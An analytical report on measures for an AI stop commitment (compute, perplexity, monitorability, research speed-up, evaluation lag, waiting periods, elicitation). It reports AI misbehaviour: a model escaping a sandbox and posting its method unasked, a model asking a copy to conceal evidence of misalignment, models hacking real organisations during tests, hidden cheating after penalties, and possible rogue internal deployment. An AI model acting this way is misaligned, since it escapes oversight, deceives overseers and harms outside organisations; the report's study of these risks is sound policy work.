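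But METR's figure and Anthropic's threshold don't measure quite the same thing. The 2025 policy compared growth in effective compute with its 2018 to 2024 average, while METR compared growth in benchmark scores with a period that began in March 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes current progress look like a bigger acceleration. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

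The cause of the acceleration also matters. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for around 80% of it. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. A promise that counts all acceleration would be close to its limit at 1.9, while one that counts only AI's contribution would have more room.

Even if the two definitions matched, METR's data could not settle whether Anthropic had reached twofold, because two lies well inside the interval. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR judged that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's September finding and Cotra's reading are therefore both defensible, so the estimate alone cannot settle whether a developer must stop. The promise also needs a rule for whether the developer must stop when the best estimate reaches two or as soon as two becomes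 plausible. Under the second rule, Anthropic would already have had to stop.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the estimate, because it depends on scores for unreleased models and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster, which is a fair point, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. But METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

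Staff opinion can't substitute for measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Research speed is still worth tracking because it can reveal a danger that compute thresholds miss. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a developer tracking only compute growth would have seen nothing unusual. However, a speed-up is hard to predict and becomes visible only after several models have appeared. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

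### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposed thresholds rest partly on perplexity, which its 30 November statement called the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. To calculate it, the developer runs the model through a text that it did not see in training, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms. For a text of *N* tokens:

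log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −0.223, which add up to −2.302. Dividing by three and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.77 and a perplexity of about 2.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

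Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and described what its models could do at each level. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
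| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

A developer can track perplexity during pre-training and halt the run when it falls to a set limit, which is a big practical advantage over capability tests. The developer can even forecast the result. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final score on the company's own code from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute cap doesn't account for. And it doesn't go out of date as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, which have repeatedly become too easy for new models.

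A developer that can forecast the score still can't forecast what the model will be able to do. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what the 0.68–0.70 range will bring. He thinks a rapid series of advances in pre-training, like the one his models produced in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that the scores and the mathematics improved together but doubts that this shows one caused the other, since everything about these models was improving over time.

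Comparing companies is even harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's scores are based on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. A rival that trained on less code could score badly on it and still have the better model for biology. Pachocki admits that, for this reason, code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could even choose its training data so that its model did badly on the test text.

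The score also depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with logarithms that add up to −80 for each. A model whose software cuts the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.80, while one whose software cuts it into 80 scores 1.00, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might report bits per byte instead. This measure divides by the length of the raw text rather than the number of tokens, so differences in how companies cut the text don't affect it.

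Microsoft has made one direct comparison, testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a shared measure is feasible when rivals cooperate. Anthropic says it prefers capability tests but, according to thezvi, has not named a specific alternative.

The most serious objection is that perplexity misses skills that a model acquires after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5, released in that period, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to stop at a perplexity slightly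 below GPT-4's, the promise would probably not have held back any of its early reasoning models.

A limit is also hard to place because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits would permit bigger and bigger jumps.

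Like Pachocki's proposal, the later statement by Altman and Brockman did not set a first limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement also left out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The statement also calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which perplexity can't measure. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting text than even a fairly small version of GPT-3, which nobody would have called superintelligent. OpenAI would need a different measure for this kind of limit, and it hasn't proposed one. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. He expects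 monitorability and alignment to be the limiting factors for progress in the immediate term.

### Monitorability

OpenAI's condition for going past the first threshold is monitorability, meaning how well people, or AI systems working for them, can tell what a model is doing. This now depends heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki's example of a milestone that might justify going further is a successor to the tools for reading this reasoning.

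METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model worked on a software task while a second model reviewed its actions and flagged any attempt to pursue a side task. METR measured how often the monitor was right, how its accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models, and how much it helped to let the monitor read the first model's reasoning. A developer could therefore pass such a test by using a stronger monitor on the same model, so a promise based on the test would have to specify the monitor.

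It would also have to specify both the share of harmful cases a monitor must catch and the share of harmless ones it may wrongly flag. Imagine that a company's models carry out a million tasks a day and do something harmful in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would miss five and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The 95% detection rate alone would not show that the company's staff had to search through more than 10,000 alerts to find 95 real ones.

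Monitorability suits a condition for resuming because it bears directly on whether people are still in control. But a developer can measure it only after it has a model, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Pachocki expects that as perplexity falls further, models will become more aware of testing and current auditing methods will work less well. Setting a target for monitorability can also spoil the measurement. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing them down. A company under pressure to reach a monitorability score could end up with a model whose reasoning looks clean but gives its overseers no useful information.

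An outside evaluator could run the tests if the company gave it access to the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI has not said what score would be good enough.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps the idea of AGI but divides it into three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining them. An autonomous system carries out long tasks without much human oversight. A general one handles a wide range of work, including tasks nobody trained it for. An intelligent one, in his sense, matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but not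 general, because it can only drive.

Aguirre would apply stricter rules to systems that are strong in more of the three properties. A developer would have to register the training of a system strong in two of them, and would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training one strong in all three. His outright prohibition depends on compute instead. Until countries agree to raise the cap, it applies to any model that takes more than 10^27 operations to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second. The speed limit covers some of what a training cap misses, since a model can often do better by computing for longer or running in many copies.

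Under this proposal, a developer knows what it may still build, which is mostly not true of the other proposals. A company could make an excellent general adviser if it left out autonomy, or a fully autonomous laboratory robot if it kept the robot narrow. That makes the proposal attractive to a company that wants to stop short of AGI and stay in business.

The weak point is that autonomy is easy to add. A customer can connect a model that only answers questions to software that gives it tools and keeps asking it for the next step. The developer would have released a system with only two of the properties, and the customer would have added the third. The properties are also matters of degree. A sceptic could say that the best research agents already have all three, while their developers could reply that people still have to step in too often. The compute limits avoid that dispute, but like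 any other cap they become less restrictive as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, 10^27 operations would already achieve about seven times what they did when Aguirre proposed the limit.

### How the proposals compare

These measures are useful at different stages, so a developer would do better to combine several than to choose one. It could set a compute cap before training, halt the run if perplexity fell below an agreed figure, and test for dangerous capabilities before anyone used the model. Each could trigger a stop on its own, so that a company couldn't justify continuing by pointing to whichever measure still looked safe.

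These limits can be combined only if each has a number, and most don't. OpenAI has given no number for its perplexity limit, its monitorability criterion or its limit relative to people. Aguirre gives numbers for compute but none for autonomy, generality or intelligence, and company frameworks mostly describe their capability thresholds in words.

| Proxy | When the developer knows | Who can check | Main weakness | Number |
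|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Data-centre owners, roughly | Loosens as algorithms improve | 10^24 or 10^27 in proposed bans |
| Dangerous capabilities | After training | The developer and any testers it admits | Vague wording and indirect evidence | Mostly none |
| Research speed-up | After several models | Anyone with scores for unreleased models | Result depends on the baseline, and the error is wide | Twofold, sustained |
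| Perplexity | During pre-training, with a forecast beforehand | Rivals that share a test text and a way of cutting it up | Misses skills from post-training | None |
| Monitorability | After training | Evaluators who can see the model's reasoning and actions | Models may behave differently under test | None |
| Aguirre's three properties | After training | A national authority | Customers can add autonomy | None for the properties; 10^27 operations for the ban |

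## How long after training developers learn what a model can do

A developer can set a compute cap before training starts, but it can test for dangerous capabilities only once it has a model. The evaluation lag is the time between the end of training and when someone reliably knows that the model has a given ability. This can take the developer's own staff days to months, and it usually takes the public longer.

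### Before training ends

Developers can partly predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also described a task on which extrapolation would have been misleading, which was to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

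Companies still make such forecasts. During its 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR saw the company's predictions of a future model's scores, according to a passage that thezvi quotes. But a predicted score, like perplexity, doesn't show which abilities will come with it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. The company said it had not specifically trained the model to hack, and that the skill had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

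During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and can test them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests) mentions dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained snapshots as well as the final version. If a snapshot fails a safety test, the developer can stop before the model becomes more capable. A pass is much less informative, because the rest of the training may add the dangerous ability that the snapshot lacked.

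The outside team that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, but never had access to the version that OpenAI released. According to OpenAI's system card, that version had relevant improvements, such as handling longer texts. A commitment to stop should therefore require the developer to repeat the tests after the last round of training.

### The first days of internal use

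Employees often start using a new model well before its developer has finished testing it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Before that use began, Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour alignment review, which it had not done with earlier models. In a day, a company can run automated tests and read some of the results, but it can't give the model many long projects and see how it behaves.

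Some of the most alarming behaviour in that system card came from early versions of the model. In one test, a researcher asked the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

Internal use is also one of the main ways a company finds out what its model does. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and told METR about the incidents it found. METR's June evaluation of the model said the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment (METR, 2026). A developer that kept its staff away from a new model until it had finished every test might never see such incidents. But seeing few or no incidents during internal use doesn't prove that a model is safe. METR said it might become more worried if later models caused far fewer incidents,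 because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional evaluation before release could not settle the question, since outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Internal use is itself dangerous. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR's *Featured Research* dates the full report to 19 May, at least seven weeks after the period it covered.

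A promise that requires testing only before release would not cover a company's internal use of a model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block internal deployment if they judged the risks unacceptable. Anthropic has already postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks to its internal and commercial launches had caused "costly delays". Those costs are the reason for a written rule on testing before internal use, since a company will be tempted to shorten the review when its engineers are waiting for a better tool.

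### Outside testing and the release date

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. It spent the intervening seven months testing the model and making it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Some of the public used GPT-4 before the announcement, because Microsoft had built it into its Bing search engine in February.

Two years later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation could plausibly speed up a test with a fixed set of questions, but it helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If this single anonymous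 recollection is accurate, a one-week test of GPT-4 would have missed them.

A week can be long enough to answer a narrow question about a model. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He postponed the launch, and after almost a week of extra tests the team concluded the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), retelling a Bloomberg story, says he found the delay painful because rivals were also rushing to launch models. Anthropic was checking for one danger it had already defined and planned for. Testing whether a model matches people across most cognitive work would take far longer.

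According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. The time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Evaluators first set up access and try the model on a small set of practice tasks. During this stage they choose and adjust the harness, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in repeated steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but often take longer because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards people check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

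The public often waits longer than that. The table compares release dates with the dates on which METR added each model to its page.

| Model | Release | METR's listing | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
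| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |

The tests are much the same for every model, so difficulty alone can't explain the differences in timing. METR has limited staff and skips some releases, and its timing also depends on when developers give it access. METR worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published its evaluation on release day. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is dated the day that model launched in September 2026. The public can therefore have an outside evaluation on release day if the developer gives evaluators access early enough, and the developer could also give them access before internal use begins.

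### Late discoveries and changed models

When a model's known abilities grow after its release, either people have learned something new about the same model or the developer has changed it. Both happened with Mythos Preview.

METR evaluated an early version of the model in March 2026 and listed the result on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon only once a model is public and METR is confident in the figure, so Anthropic may have known the result much earlier. METR put the horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

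The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested whether Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. These results don't show how much of the model's ability AISI missed in April, because they come from different versions. The newer version also may not be twice as good. If the two versions were equally capable, luck alone would produce a gain at least that large nearly one time in five. To measure how long it takes to discover what a model can do, AISI would have to retest the April version using the methods it has learned since.

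A figure can also change while the model stays the same. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its measurements. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, published less than two weeks before, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A company that had promised to stop at 13 hours would have had to stop in February and could have resumed in March with the same model.

Sometimes the evidence of what a model can do is already in the developer's records, but nobody has looked. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three real organisations during tests of how well its models could hack. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that staff discovered this after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Nobody had noticed the break-ins during the tests, which Anadolu Agency reported dated back to April.

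Google's case is harder to interpret. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, the company reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google may have known about the attacks for much of the four months in between. Outsiders can't tell whether a company hasn't found something or just hasn't announced it. A stop commitment can deal with this by setting deadlines for both running the tests and reporting the results.

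### What the lag does to a promise to stop

Suppose a developer promises to stop before AGI and relies on tests of finished models. If a test shows that a new model is AGI, the developer has already broken its promise, and locking the model away or deleting it won't undo that. If staff have been using the model for a month, some of its work may also be in the code and training data for the next one.

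Anthropic's recent training runs show that the public may learn about a model months after its training ends. METR's November report on the company covered three unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, The Indian Express reported. By the time METR's report came out, Anthropic had trained two more models after Model 2, and its staff were using the most capable of them. METR had been examining the company's data since mid-August.

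Reviews of a company's reasoning also arrive late. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, when Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, for over two months. METR objected to the staff survey and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters in a small sample.

An outside evaluator that must wait for the company's report and then spend weeks reviewing it can't stop development in time. It needs access during training, and the company should not be allowed to start training the next model until the evaluator has finished assessing the current one.

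### The waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a waiting period at Anthropic and proposed a longer one in law. Both deal with one part of this problem, the use of a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, but exempts safety and security work. The legal wait would last 60 to 90 days and apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, and an agency could extend it substantially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

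How much these waits amount to depends on how fast AI is improving. If time horizons double every *D* days, then over a wait of *w* days the frontier advances by

2^(*w*/*D*) − 1

AISI and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can handle, were doubling about every four months, or 122 days. At that rate, horizons grow by about 8% in 14 days, 41% in 60 and 67% in 90. If the best model could handle 16-hour tasks on the first day, the best model would handle tasks of about 17 hours after 14 days and almost 27 hours after 90.

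In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The choice between these figures makes a large difference to the longer waits.

| Doubling time | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| 122 days | 8% | 41% | 67% |
| 89 days | 12% | 60% | 102% |

These percentages roughly show how far rivals would advance while one company held back its newest model. They probably overstate how far the company would fall behind, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model. If a law made every company wait, the most advanced models would improve more slowly, and no company would fall as far behind.

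Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach one it can no longer stop. He assumes, generously, that nobody makes progress during the waits. The policy then delays disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days, and he suspects it would take fewer than six generations. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days. But Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its rivals will do the same, and Häggström rejects that condition. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and should preferably give up the project.

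Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

This is partly right, because a fixed wait does little at today's pace but would matter more if development sped up. If a generation takes two months, a 14-day wait makes it about a quarter longer. If AI cut the time to a week, the same wait would make each generation three times as long. A company that never used a new model for research within 14 days could go through at most 26 generations a year, however fast its models worked, compared with about six under a 60-day wait and four under a 90-day one. But Häggström's total of 84 days doesn't depend on how long each generation takes. Those days would be valuable only if somebody used them to decide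 whether to go on, and Anthropic's waiting period doesn't require that decision.

The wait ends on a set date, whatever the tests have found. Fourteen days is about as long as METR needs for a single time-horizon evaluation when little goes wrong, and far less than the two months GPT-4's testers reportedly needed to find some of its dangerous abilities. A 90-day wait, but not a 60-day one, would have covered the 73 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and METR's listing. A longer wait would still not settle what result is good enough. As Business Standard points out, there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

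A drafter could fix part of this by making the waiting period a minimum. The company would have to wait at least 60 days, for example, and until an outside evaluator had tested the final version and agreed that it was below the limit. If the evaluator couldn't tell, the wait would continue.

The rule needs to define just as carefully when the clock starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers keep adjusting models after that, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. If small updates don't restart the clock, a company could release a large improvement as a series of them, none of which "advances the frontier" by much, and never have to wait. The rule should also cover snapshots saved during training, since a partly trained model may already be a better researcher than the company's last finished one.

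The exemption for safety work is sensible, because otherwise safety researchers would have to study a new model with older and weaker tools. But it also means the model is in use from the first day, so the danger of a rogue deployment begins then. The exemption is hard to enforce, because the same work can improve both safety and capability. For example, a technique that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it both safer and a better programmer.

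## Why test results understate what a model can do

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave GPT-6 Astra 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. The model had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Astra solved two, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). There is little reason to doubt those two proofs, because an independent program checked every step.

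The 66 failures are much harder to interpret, because Astra ran out of budget on all of them and may have either lacked the mathematical idea or had it but failed to express it in Lean. The second possibility is realistic, since an 18-page proof that another OpenAI model had found earlier took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) warns that scores on its benchmark may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

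A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but one that fails might have succeeded on another attempt, with different tools or a larger budget. This is a problem for a commitment to stop, because the developer continues for as long as its tests come back negative. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that bring out a model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better elicitation.

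### The harness

In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with two harnesses, both published on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories.

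| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness could have kept paying for more reasoning without finding out how good Astra was at these games.

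ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. A stop commitment should use the higher score, because the company's staff and customers will use whatever software works best. A developer that had promised to stop at 80% could have continued development by testing Astra only in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already found this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the company came to doubt Sol's low scores, because the model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. Sol's scores tripled when OpenAI enabled two settings, which kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed its history. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but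 Sol finished all six levels with the settings enabled. A company that had promised to stop at a certain score would have much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low one.

Adding features to the software around a model doesn't always improve its results. Adamczewski and Bloom let their agent delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers, although neither feature had improved accuracy on a similar benchmark. Evaluators can't tell in advance which changes will help, so a good result with one version of the software doesn't rule out a much better result with another.

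### The budget

In Epoch AI's official test, each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
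| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra had solved problems 74 and 126 in the official test. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have cut those attempts off before they succeeded.

None of the successful attempts was expensive, but Epoch AI had to pay for all the failures too. The official test cost about $20,000, while Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts. Few evaluators can spend that much on one benchmark, but a government that wanted to hack a rival's power grid could spend far more, and so could a developer that wanted its model to design its successor.

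By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes anyone's solutions by any method, so it doesn't prove that Astra could have solved 17. But anyone who took Astra's 3% in September as the limit of what AI could do on these problems would have been wrong within two months.

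Giving every model the same test budget makes comparisons between them fair. But a developer that has promised to stop should estimate how much a serious user would spend on the dangerous task, then test with a larger budget.

### Improvement without a new pre-training run

A model can also get better after the test. In an early study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed published techniques such as better prompts, web browsing, and generating many answers and choosing the best. They estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from each. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some matched more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

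A fivefold gain on a task means that a model trained with 10^25 operations performs that task as well as one trained with 5 × 10^25. But each gain applied to a particular benchmark, so multiplying them together doesn't give a total for a model. Many of these techniques have also become standard since 2023, so a new model usually has them before anyone tests it.

No recent estimate appears to cover as many techniques in the same unit. The newest figures, which measure test scores, are still large. OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score without retraining, and Astra's score differed by 37 points between its two harnesses. These are striking cases from one unusual benchmark, so they show how big the gap can be but are weak evidence of its usual size.

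Sometimes a model can already do a task without any improvements, but nobody has asked it to. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had made advances on ten open mathematics problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced roughly half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* collected similar reports, including one that both Sol and Fable had proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces.

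Alpöge works for a rival of OpenAI, and his claim still needs to be tested in a public, like-for-like comparison. Knowing which problems an AI has just solved also helps a great deal, because nobody then wastes time on the hopeless ones. But if he is right, customers were already using a model that could do research mathematics at this level, and no test had shown it.

### Tests that are too easy

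When a model passes almost everything in a test, the evaluator learns the least that it can do and very little about the most. METR's time horizons have run into this problem. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is 50%), and *β* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer.

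Suppose *β* is 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would complete 98%. An evaluator could easily miss that difference. On 64-hour tasks, the models would succeed 20% and 50% of the time. That difference is much easier to detect, but the evaluator needs enough tasks of that length.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a skilled person eight hours or longer, and only five take 16 hours or longer. With so few long tasks, METR could put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" but could not tell whether it was 20 hours or 100. A developer that had promised to stop at 40 hours could not have used this result to determine whether its model had reached that limit.

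The estimates were already becoming imprecise before that. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing how noisy the measurement is. METR (2026) also found that its results depended more on choices in the statistical analysis as models solved more of the suite.

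Extending the trend isn't a safe way to guess what lies beyond the longest tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

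Other groups have had the same trouble as METR. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, predicted that they could pass a seven-minute horizon by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tasks on Astra in 2026 and found that it solved nearly all of them. The paper roughly estimated Astra's horizon at anywhere from eight minutes to an hour.

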